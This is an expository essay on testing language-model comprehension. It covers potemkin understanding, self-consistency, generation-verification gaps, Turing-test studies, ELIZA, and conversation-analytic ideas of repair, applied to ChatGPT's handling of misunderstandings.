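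A few of the errors the researchers report are also debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends, after years of "sketching designs", decide to build a house, and one of them, Bob, sketches a design for it. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 replied that the story mentions him doing so once. The researchers marked this wrong because of the earlier years of sketching, but the answer is a fair report of what the story says about Bob. They had a better case for marking GPT-4 wrong when it said that the first sketch showed two storeys, which can't be determined from the story.

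When a sentence had to contain certain words in set positions, GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its sentence met the conditions than at writing one that did. For example, it often failed when the researchers asked for a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last. A person would also find the checking trivial. The paradox therefore describes open-ended writing, where many answers are acceptable, not all writing.

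### Potemkins

A model can also fail to use an idea that it has just explained. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to supply a rhyming word when completing a poem in that scheme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that no person would give this combination of answers, and builds a theory of testing around such cases.

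The theory starts with X, the set of all strings relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, X includes possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to every string it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables has an incorrect interpretation, and will get both the definition and the poems wrong in the same way.

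Exams for people depend on such regularity. There are endless ways to misunderstand a haiku in principle, but people use only a few of them, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions that does this a keystone set. Formally, S is a keystone set if it is a minimal set such that, for every f in F_h,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

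Suppose a model gives the correct definition of a haiku but also counts any three short lines about nature as one, an interpretation that no person has. It passes the definition question, which is enough to rule out the 5-8-5 mistake, but misclassifies poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding: the model's interpretation f agrees with the correct interpretation f\* on the whole keystone set, but f ≠ f\*. Each string on which they differ is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, settlements that were only façades.

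A keystone set is a set of questions that people can all answer correctly only if they understand a concept. It is guaranteed to test models equally well if they misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. If they misunderstand in other ways, a high mark in a law or economics exam may be much weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student.

To find out how common potemkins are, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to use each concept by classifying examples, writing an example that met certain conditions, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had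 done so, the overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

The classification error rate is on a different scale from the rates for writing and editing. A model that guessed between "yes" and "no" would be wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got 27.5% of the classifications wrong. The rates for writing and editing are not doubled, so 0.40 means 40% wrong. Classifying had the lowest share of wrong answers, even though its reported rate is the highest.

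Even so, being wrong about a quarter of the time is poor for a system that has just given the right definition. How much this error rate reveals about understanding depends on the concept. In game theory, where the answer can be calculated, between 9% and 27% of the models' classifications were wrong. For psychological biases, the range was 31% to 41%. The bias questions asked whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, for example, naive cynicism. The correct answer was whatever most of three psychologists had said, so if they split two to one, the psychologist in the minority would have counted as wrong too.

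Some of the writing tasks also required keeping track of several constraints at once. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs, sometimes with no number repeated, in which a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A person who understood Pareto optimality well could still make a mistake filling in such a table. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, which suggests that keeping track of the constraints was a large part of the difficulty. After looking at examples, Mancoridis and colleagues dismissed the concern that people would fail too, but they did not give people the same test.

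*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the keystone assumption on the grounds that students memorise definitions and standard problems, and pass exams without much understanding. If so, some people can define a concept they can't use, and a definition is not a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by also requiring the models to classify several examples correctly, which made later success only modestly more likely. The objection weakens the claim that people don't fail in this way, but the models' failures are still failures of understanding, because a student who can recite a definition but not apply it hasn't understood the concept either.

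The researchers also tested whether a model had one consistent wrong idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. They had each model write an example or a non-example of the concept, then asked it in a separate request whether the result was an example. The incoherence score is also doubled, so it is twice the rate at which a model disagreed with itself. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it disagreed with itself in 32% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which were trained to reason before answering, scored 0.04 and 0.03, or disagreement in 2% and 1.5% of cases.

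The reasoning models looked worse on an automated version of the test. The model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, wrote related questions, answered them and then graded its own answers. In one case, Claude identified second cousins correctly, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered "third cousins", and rejected that answer when grading it. The overall rate was 0.62, and o3-mini's was 0.66, or 33% wrong. The researchers call this a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. But the test also counts any slip in an answer, even in arithmetic, as a misunderstanding of the concept. GPT-4o was the least coherent model on the earlier measure and one of the better ones on this, so the two tests probably measure different weaknesses.

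### Models that agree with themselves

Consistent answers might seem to be a sign of good comprehension. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured consistency across 491 concepts in ten models, mostly newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. In each test, a model had to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. Some models answered the original question correctly, rewrote it correctly and then failed to choose "none of the above".

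Chance agreement differs between tests, so they adjusted the scores. If C is the share of cases in which a model agreed with itself and p is the share expected by chance, the adjusted score is

(C − p) / (1 − p)

A model whose answers were consistent in 80% of cases on a yes-or-no test would score (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Consistency varied considerably between models, and a model could be consistent on one type of test and inconsistent on another.

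Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a collection of clinical mistakes that models had made and physicians had confirmed. They recorded how often each model repeated the mistakes connected with each medical concept, and controlled for its performance on ordinary medical exam questions. Models with higher consistency scores repeated more of the mistakes. They estimated that a 0.2 increase in the consistency score was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

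A model's approval of its own writing shows that it applies the same standard when it writes and when it checks, but the standard may be wrong. Someone who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write poems in that form and approve every one. The standard may also be so low that the model approves whatever it sees, including its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that their measure does not fully separate consistency from a tendency to approve.

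One of their tests, which asks a model to produce a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then judge the result, deserves particular suspicion. Without this test, the link with clinical mistakes is much weaker. In triage questions, which ask how urgently a patient needs care, a common mistake was to give broadly sound advice but leave out a warning sign or a follow-up step. The same tolerance for omissions could lead a model to score well on the consistency test and advise a patient badly.

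The link between consistency and mistakes also holds only across models. Within any one model, the concepts it treated most consistently were not reliably the ones it got wrong more often. Ten models, with no experiment to separate causes, are too little to conclude that more consistency causes more mistakes. Still, the results are good evidence against using a model's agreement with itself to measure comprehension, which has to be checked against the text or the world.

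### Recognising an answer without being able to give it

West and colleagues found models that wrote better than they judged. Other researchers often report the reverse, called the generation-verification gap, in which models are better at checking an answer than at producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three types of this gap in *The Future of Facts*. A computational gap occurs when a problem is easier to check than to solve. An aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who can recognise great prose but can't write it. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list.

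Researchers studied the factual gap by inventing facts that no model could have seen before, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight small and medium-sized open models on ten differently worded sentences for each of 150 such facts and tested the models throughout training. The models learned to answer "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" before they could answer "What is the cure?" When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the answer, but lost the ability to recognise it slowly and only in part.

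GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts. The researchers asked them about share prices, which people write about a lot; basketball scores, which get less coverage; and lottery numbers, which get hardly any. The models could neither give nor recognise many of the older and more obscure facts. They could recognise but not give the answers in a middle range, and they could do both for recent, well-covered facts.

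These results don't contradict those of West and colleagues, because the tests draw on different sources of information. In the story about the house, everything needed for the answer was in the text, and the model had to read it closely. For Hoibalbali, the information was in the model's weights, and the question served as a reminder. A verification question gives the model a possible answer to confirm or reject, much as the user's correction told ChatGPT about the broken bottle. A correct answer given with that much help is weaker evidence of understanding than one the model has to find by itself.

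Models can also be worse at verification than they appear. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a set of facts, then on a version with updated answers. The models switched to giving the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they confirmed both the new and the old. No sentence in their training had ruled out the old answers. A tester who asked only about the new answers would therefore see a perfect score. To account for this, Davidson and colleagues gave equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

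A mismatch between the answers a model produces and the answers it judges correct isn't always a fault. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both answer the same question correctly, yet a sensible speaker will say the first far more often. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but few people would name oganesson if asked for an example. The probability that a model produces an answer therefore reflects both how correct the answer is and how common it is.

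They derive a correction by asking how a perfectly consistent speaker would behave. Let p_V be the probability that the speaker judges an answer correct, p_G the probability of giving it when asked for a correct answer, and p_G′ the probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect one. Then

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r

where r depends on how the speaker chooses among the available answers, and they treat it as roughly 1. Suppose that a model asked for a noble gas says "helium" with probability 0.4 and "oganesson" with probability 0.001. Asked for something that is not a noble gas, it says them with probabilities 0.004 and 0.00001. In both cases the ratio is 100, so a consistent model should be equally confident that each is a noble gas, although it says one of them 400 times as often.

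Even after this correction, real models produce answers that they would reject. Rodriguez and colleagues used the corrected score to train three models on instruction-following, coding and questions about categories. The correlation between producing and judging rose by up to 27 percentage points more than with the best earlier method, and the models became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. At least part of the gap therefore comes from training, and developers can reduce it.

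### How much of the gap is left

The two best-known studies tested old models. West and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newest system Mancoridis and colleagues tested dates from early 2025. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related failure called the reversal curse, in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. They report that reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer's words are. They call models' understanding in use real but uneven.

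In some recent tests, a lack of comprehension is hard to tell from a lenient reading. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to spot faults in definitions of technical terms. No model caught 69 of the faulty definitions, most of which were incomplete. One described a conversational mode of operation, in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", but left out that the interaction is between a user and a system. Another described a way of loading pages into a computer's memory but left out that the pages load only when something refers to them. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted this second definition even though its own reasoning included the missing condition, so it evidently knew the concept. It had supplied the condition without reporting the omission, as people do when they read a sloppy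 sentence charitably. The researchers say that people would struggle to notice such omissions too.

It is often unclear how people would do on the same tests. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models proposed counterexamples to definitions of concepts such as "expert" and then repaired the definitions. Repeating this process brought little benefit. The researchers took this as a sign of weakness, but acknowledged that a fair comparison would have people play the same game. Philosophers have long worked on such definitions and have settled few of them.

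*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), the most direct update of the potemkin test, replaces words with 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in this form. The models then had to use each rule in five other ways: write it as a program, sort valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty example, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. They got all five right for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

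Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five parts of a puzzle. If a model passed each part 85% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). The real scores were 7 to 19 points higher than independent failures would give, because a model that passed one part of a puzzle was more likely to pass the others. We would expect this if some puzzles are easier than others, or if a model that has grasped a rule can often use it in several ways.

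Beger and colleagues also looked at puzzles for which a model had written a program that passed the original examples. When the model's answer on another part was wrong, that answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. They describe this as models contradicting rules that they have stated correctly. The figure is low partly because a wrong answer has to conflict with a fully correct program. Still, it shows that in most cases the model was not following a slightly different rule of its own, so it either slipped or never connected the rule with the new task.

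The models passed all five parts only 1% to 8% of the time on 50 new handmade puzzles. The team kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it could produce the correct grid, but that check doesn't measure how many people would pass all five parts. Most of the models ran with their reasoning effort set low, so the scores probably understate their ability. Even so, the scores are low enough to show that a correct answer in one format is a poor guide to the others.

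A smaller experiment helps distinguish failure to grasp a rule from inconsistency in applying it. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five parts and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it attempted five different parts once each, and in 20.2% when it attempted a single part five times. If its earlier passes had concealed large gaps in understanding, varying the task should have produced far more failures than repeating it. On puzzles that GPT-5.4 can already solve in several ways, most of the remaining failures seem to come from inconsistency between attempts, with a small additional weakness in carrying a rule from one use to another.

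## How can a conversation show whether someone has understood?

In a conversation, a tester can build each question on the last answer, whereas puzzles and exam questions test a model one item at a time. Each reply also gives some evidence of how the partner interpreted what came before. People have used conversation as a test in two different ways. In one, a judge talks to an unknown partner and decides whether it seems human. In the other, an analyst goes through the exchange turn by turn and checks how each reply fits the turn it answers.

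### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most modern versions, the interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine.

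Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not a pass mark.

One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the imitation game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

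### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. People often call it the first chatbot, though according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) he meant it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, ranked them, and applied an associated rule. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes Weizenbaum's example, which turns "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah" whatever "blah" means. If ELIZA found no keyword, it could fall back on a phrase such as "Please go on".

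In its best-known script, ELIZA played a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's words back into questions. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Down* that this role suited ELIZA because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

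Several early users believed that ELIZA had real insight into their lives. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, their sense of intimacy lasted after Weizenbaum had explained how the program worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The tendency to see human qualities in a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect. Anyone can inspect ELIZA's rules and see that they work the same way for "unhappy" as for "blah", so nothing in the program corresponded to its users' feeling of being understood.

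### Controlled Turing tests

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from the recruitment site Prolific. The interrogator chatted side by side with another participant and a program, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

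A program that nobody could tell from a person would win half of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73% with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with the same persona. GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama won 38% with instructions to pass as human but no persona. GPT-4o, also without a persona, won 21%, and ELIZA won 23%.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

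Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that human players received and had it write its own role instructions. Judges correctly identified the person in 17 of 36 final verdicts, were wrong in 16 and were undecided in three. There was no sign of the clear advantage for judges that Segersven and Henttonen had predicted, though 36 verdicts are too few to rule out a modest one. The result casts doubt on Bergen's remark, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked it out, with some help from a rule that matched the length of its answers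 to the human player's.

Speech may still be harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly.

### What the judges were judging

Passing the Turing test means that the judges could not reliably pick out the person. The win rates are the best evidence that this doesn't measure comprehension. GPT-4.5 won twice as often when it was given the persona of a shy young person, but that description is unlikely to have doubled its comprehension of English. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, but no one would conclude that it comprehends as much.

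The interrogators rarely tested comprehension. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, and one of the more reliable signs of a person was *not* knowing something. Many of those who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed ruder or more sarcastic than an AI would be. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how closely a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human being. This explains how a program could beat real people, who don't always match that idea.

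Segersven and Henttonen asked their judges for a reason after every question, which gave them 178 reasons to classify. A third were about language, especially colloquial Finnish, and judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. Only nine were about how an answer fitted the earlier conversation. The judgements based on these reasons were no more accurate than guessing, but nine are too few to tell whether the method works.

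*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that Jones and Bergen's interrogators got worse at spotting the program as they played more rounds, which should not happen in a well-run test. Its own version of the test adds a quiz beforehand and bonus payments. More careful judges might well lower the program's win rates, but they would still be deciding who seems human.

Jones and Bergen have a good argument against the suggestion that the models won by superficial tricks. To win, a program has to seem more human than the real person in the other chat, and slang alone wouldn't achieve that if the program's replies ignored what the interrogator wrote. A pass is therefore some evidence that a model can follow small talk. But an interrogator can notice a misreading only if something later in the conversation depends on the misread sentence, which is rare in eight messages of small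 talk.

In the same paper, Turing described a more searching kind of conversation, the oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an interrogator questioning a witness about a sonnet the witness has written, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing treated this as the imitation game with one player left out, but the interrogator is no longer judging who seems human. Each question responds to the last answer, and a reply is good only if it deals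 with that particular question.

### How a turn displays a reading of the one before

Conversation analysis studies this kind of fit in ordinary talk. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed it in the 1960s and 1970s from ethnomethodology, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's study of the methods people use to make everyday activities recognisable to one another. According to *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024), conversation analysts closely study recordings of naturally occurring talk to see how people take turns, how one turn leads to another, and how people deal with misunderstandings.

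Suppose Ana says, "It's cold in here." If Ben shuts the window, he has taken this as a request. If he says, "Isn't it?", he has taken it as a remark about the weather. If he says, "I told you to bring a jumper," he has taken it as a complaint. Ana can tell from Ben's response how he took her words, without guessing what is in his mind, and so can anyone who has a recording.

Eisenmann and colleagues explain Sacks's view that a turn in a conversation displays an understanding of the previous turn and can also change what that turn means. If Ana only meant to make a remark, but thanks Ben when he responds by shutting the window, her remark becomes a request and his action a favour for both of them.

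Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, argued that ordinary talk routinely shows how people understand one another, and so lets them notice when their understandings differ and correct the problem. He used the term "intersubjectivity" for the shared understanding that people maintain in this way.

### Repair

Conversation analysts use the term "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The trouble source is the word or turn that caused the problem. In 1977, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks sorted repairs by who starts them and who completes them. In these invented examples, Ana always produces the trouble source.

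| | Ana completes the repair | Ben completes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana starts it** | Ana says, "See you on Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday." | Ana can't remember the name of a woman in her choir, and Ben supplies it. |
| **Ben starts it** | Ben asks, "Which day?" and Ana says, "Wednesday." | Ana says, "See you on Tuesday," and Ben says, "You mean Wednesday." |

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* reports that a listener who notices a problem usually gives the speaker a chance to fix it.

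Repairs also differ in when they start. In a manuscript from about 1971, probably a draft of that article, Sacks and Schegloff wrote that most repair starts in one of three turns: the one that contains the trouble, the listener's next turn, or the original speaker's turn after that. Fewer repairs start in each successive turn.

In a second position repair, the listener starts the repair in the next turn, often with a clarifying question. In *Mm, Wat?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of 19 pairs of Dutch speakers in which one person described an odd geometric object for the other to identify. In one exchange, a listener unsure about the description of a disc suggested "horizontally", and the speaker confirmed, "yes, horizontally".

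The listener could have said "Huh?", which shows that something went wrong but not what. "Which disc?" would have located the problem. Instead, the listener suggested "horizontally", which gave the speaker a specific interpretation to accept or reject. The recordings contained 10 requests of the "Huh?" kind, 31 that located the problem, and 252 that suggested an interpretation. Describing strange objects probably calls for more checking than most conversations do, but these listeners usually showed how much they had understood, which is useful evidence for studying comprehension.

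Schegloff writes in *Third turn repair* that the most common repair starting after the next turn is third position repair, which the user made in the violin exchange. Suppose Ana is laying the table and asks Ben to fetch the glasses. He comes back with her reading glasses, and she says, "No, I meant the wine glasses." His first response showed how he had misunderstood "glasses." If he now says, "Oh, sorry, the wine glasses," he has only repeated her words, but if he brings two from the kitchen cupboard, he has used the correction to do something that it didn't spell out. Researchers have since tried corrections like Ana's on chatbots.

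Schegloff calls this kind of repair the last defence of intersubjectivity, or shared understanding, that the structure of conversation provides. If Ana had said nothing about the reading glasses, later turns would have built on the mistake, with no obvious place to correct it.

In a 2015 comparison of informal conversation in twelve languages, Mark Dingemanse and colleagues found that people start a repair, such as asking "Which one?", about once every 1.4 minutes, or about 43 times an hour. This counts only repairs that the listener starts. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, uses the figure to argue that misunderstanding is normal and that people cope with it because correction takes little effort. Typed chat should need fewer repairs, since nobody can mishear it. Still, a partner who never asks for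 clarification in a long conversation is behaving oddly by human standards, however smooth the conversation seems.

### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark explained this checking as a way to build common ground, which is what the partners in a conversation take each other to know and to have agreed so far. (This is unrelated to symbol grounding.) On the account that he and Susan Brennan published in 1991, one person presents an utterance, and it enters the common ground only when the other accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood, such as a nod, an "mm-hm", a relevant next turn or the action that the speaker asked for. How much evidence they need depends on their purpose. Someone taking down a phone number may read back every digit, while someone listening to a story about a holiday can just nod.

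People often assume they have been understood unless something suggests otherwise. Clark and Brennan thought people also look for positive evidence of understanding. But a fitting reply counts as positive evidence, so the two policies often lead to the same behaviour. Both fail when a wrong interpretation happens to produce a fitting reply. For example, Ana says on a Wednesday, "See you next Friday," meaning in two days. Ben thinks she means Friday of the following week and replies, "Looking forward to it," so neither has any reason to check.

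Abbaschian reports that people are less likely to start a repair when they know their partner is an artificial agent. An untroubled conversation with a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than one with a person, because the user may have noticed a problem and not raised it. Typing also removes some signs of trouble. Ngo and colleagues' program for detecting requests for repair worked best when it used features of the voice, such as pitch and pauses, as well as the words.

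### Making sense of random answers

A reply can seem to fit a question even when the two are unconnected. Garfinkel demonstrated this in the late 1950s with an experiment presented as research into new forms of psychotherapy. Eisenmann and colleagues describe how participants used a microphone to ask a counsellor about a serious personal problem. The counsellor could answer only yes or no, and after each answer the participant reflected on what he had said. The answers were random, but the participants heard them as answers to their questions. They often said that they saw at once what the counsellor meant, and when they didn't, they asked another question to find out what he "had in mind".

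Garfinkel called this way of making sense the documentary method of interpretation, a name he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats something she observes as a sign, or "document", of an underlying pattern, and then uses the pattern to interpret what she observes next. Suppose a student asks the counsellor whether she should leave university, and the answer is "no". She concludes that the counsellor values her education. She then asks whether she should continue her present course, and the answer is "no" again. The answers seem to conflict until she decides that the counsellor wants her to change subject. This idea explains both answers, and both now seem to support it, although she was the first to think of it.

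Eisenmann and colleagues argue that Garfinkel's participants were using the same practices that people use to make sense of any answer, not foolishly finding sense in nonsense. Ordinary talk leaves so much unsaid that nobody could follow it without these practices.

Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, thought it succeeded because users met the ordinary obligations of conversation, which include treating a partner as competent until it proves otherwise. In his view, users had to do extra work to keep the conversation going because ELIZA did not meet its own obligations, and this work made the conversation more satisfying. Weizenbaum instead wrote of "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Garfinkel designed scripts that he could disrupt, since it is easier to see how people make sense of a conversation when something stops them.

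The experiment suggests that anyone testing comprehension can check whether a reply would have seemed just as fitting if it had been chosen at random. A bare "no" or "Please go on" would have. The sonnet writer's remark that "a spring day" wouldn't scan is different, because very few random sentences would have answered the question it was responding to.

### Displayed understanding and inner states

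When conversation analysts write that a turn displays an understanding, they are describing how the speaker treats the previous turn. Many of them avoid inferring from this what the speaker was thinking. Mlynář and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of AI from conversation analysis and ethnomethodology, and say that such work focuses on the interaction rather than the individual participants, whether human or machine. Schegloff, however, was interested in the connection with psychology, and in *Conversation analysis and socially shared cognition* he presented turn-taking and repair as relevant to where interaction and cognition meet.

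Analysts can describe a great deal about human conversation without speculating about minds, so it makes sense for them to avoid such speculation. But this also means they can successfully analyze a conversation with a chatbot without addressing whether the chatbot comprehends it. Eisenmann and colleagues treat understanding as something that participants achieve together and that becomes visible in how their interaction proceeds. In that sense, a user and ELIZA could achieve understanding for several turns, even though ELIZA was replacing "I am" with "How long have you been".

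To infer comprehension from displayed understanding, a tester has to consider what else could have produced the display. This is easy in Ben's case, because people don't fetch two wine glasses by accident. But a chatbot may only be reworking the user's latest words, so the tester needs to ask for something those words don't contain. Once Ben has brought the glasses, Ana could mention that three more people are coming to dinner. If he goes back for three more glasses, he must have worked out what the glasses were for, because he can't have got the idea from the wording of her correction.

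## Does ChatGPT's handling of misunderstandings show that it does not understand?

Pütz and Esposito are more willing than many conversation analysts to draw conclusions about what produces a reply. They argue that ChatGPT's responses to corrections show that it does not understand what its users write. They base this partly on sociological theory and partly on a few short conversations.

### Communication with a partner that does not think

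Luhmann's theory, unlike many theories of communication, doesn't assume that two people must end up with the same thought. It describes communication as three selections. When a woman tells her husband that it is raining, she selects that information from everything else she could have mentioned. She also selects when and how to say it. The third selection is her husband's understanding, which for Luhmann means that he distinguishes the information from her reasons for uttering it. He might understand that it is raining, and that she is telling him because she would rather stay at home. They have communicated even if he is wrong about both.

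Whether communication occurs therefore depends on the receiver. In *Artificial Communication*, Esposito (2017) imagines someone waving a hand to chase off a fly. If an onlooker takes the wave for a goodbye, communication has occurred, even though the person waving didn't intend it. A book that nobody reads communicates nothing. Since the definition doesn't include the sender's thoughts, Esposito asks whether the sender needs to have any.

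Luhmann left open whether working with a computer could count as communication, but he described, partly as a joke, how he communicated with his box of index cards. It contained so many cross-references that a query could turn up connections he had never planned. Esposito thinks a machine has to surprise its user in much this way, while still responding to what the user asked. A watch is informative, but it shows everyone the same time. A robotic toy reacts to a child, but mostly reflects the child's own ideas. An algorithm that learns from the web reflects other people's ideas, so its user can learn something new from it.

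One of Esposito's main examples is PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. It counted the links to each page, giving more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked. Searchers got useful results based on the judgement of a great many people, even though the program ignored what the pages said and didn't try to understand them. Esposito calls this "artificial communication" and compares it to aviation, which succeeded once inventors stopped trying to build wings that flap. In her book *Artificial communication*, Esposito (2022) argues that machines will become more helpful because people learn to communicate with them, not because the machines learn to think like people.

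Pütz and Esposito apply the idea to ChatGPT. They say the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote its training texts and to the person typing. But the comparison with PageRank is weak because PageRank's formula visibly ignores the content of a page, while a language model processes the text itself, by a procedure that nobody wrote down. Training may therefore have produced some understanding even though the designers never programmed any. Luhmann's theory shows that a good conversational partner could lack understanding, but Pütz and Esposito need evidence that ChatGPT does lack it. They look for that evidence in how GPT-3.5 handled trouble in conversation.

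### Two misspelled names

In the first conversation, the user wrote that Mandy is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than "Chalres", then asked how tall "Mandi" is by comparison. ChatGPT replied that Mandy was the tallest of the three. The user then wrote that Zara is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, and asked about "Sara". ChatGPT said it couldn't determine Sara's height because the comparison contained no direct information about her.

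In each question, the user may have misspelled a name or may be asking a trick question about somebody the first sentence doesn't mention. ChatGPT's reply to one question fits a misspelling and its reply to the other fits a trick question, but it never asked which the user meant. Pütz and Esposito conclude that it did not identify any potential trouble and simply produced the text that best fitted the input. They chose the example to address the objection that people also let many ambiguities pass. People do so because those ambiguities make no difference to the answer, but here the two readings call for different answers.

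Both replies are defensible, however. Mandy and Mandi are spellings of one name, and the same message contained another slip, "Chalres", which ChatGPT corrected without comment. Zara and Sara are different names, and the second message contained no other mistakes. The reply about Sara also partly served as a clarifying question, since a user who had meant Zara would have seen immediately what to fix. A more attentive partner might still have asked, because this user had just misspelled two names. The conversation is good evidence that ChatGPT was inclined to answer rather than ask, but it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT detected the problem.

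### The violin, reworded

Pütz and Esposito used the violin conversation to test what happens after a misunderstanding becomes apparent. After ChatGPT offered sympathy for a broken violin, they used its editing function to reword the user's next message several times, leaving the first two turns unchanged. They print four of the versions.

In one of these, the user did not correct ChatGPT and only remarked that "it" had shattered and left small pieces of glass. ChatGPT switched to the bottle and gave advice about broken glass, without mentioning that it had just been talking about a broken violin.

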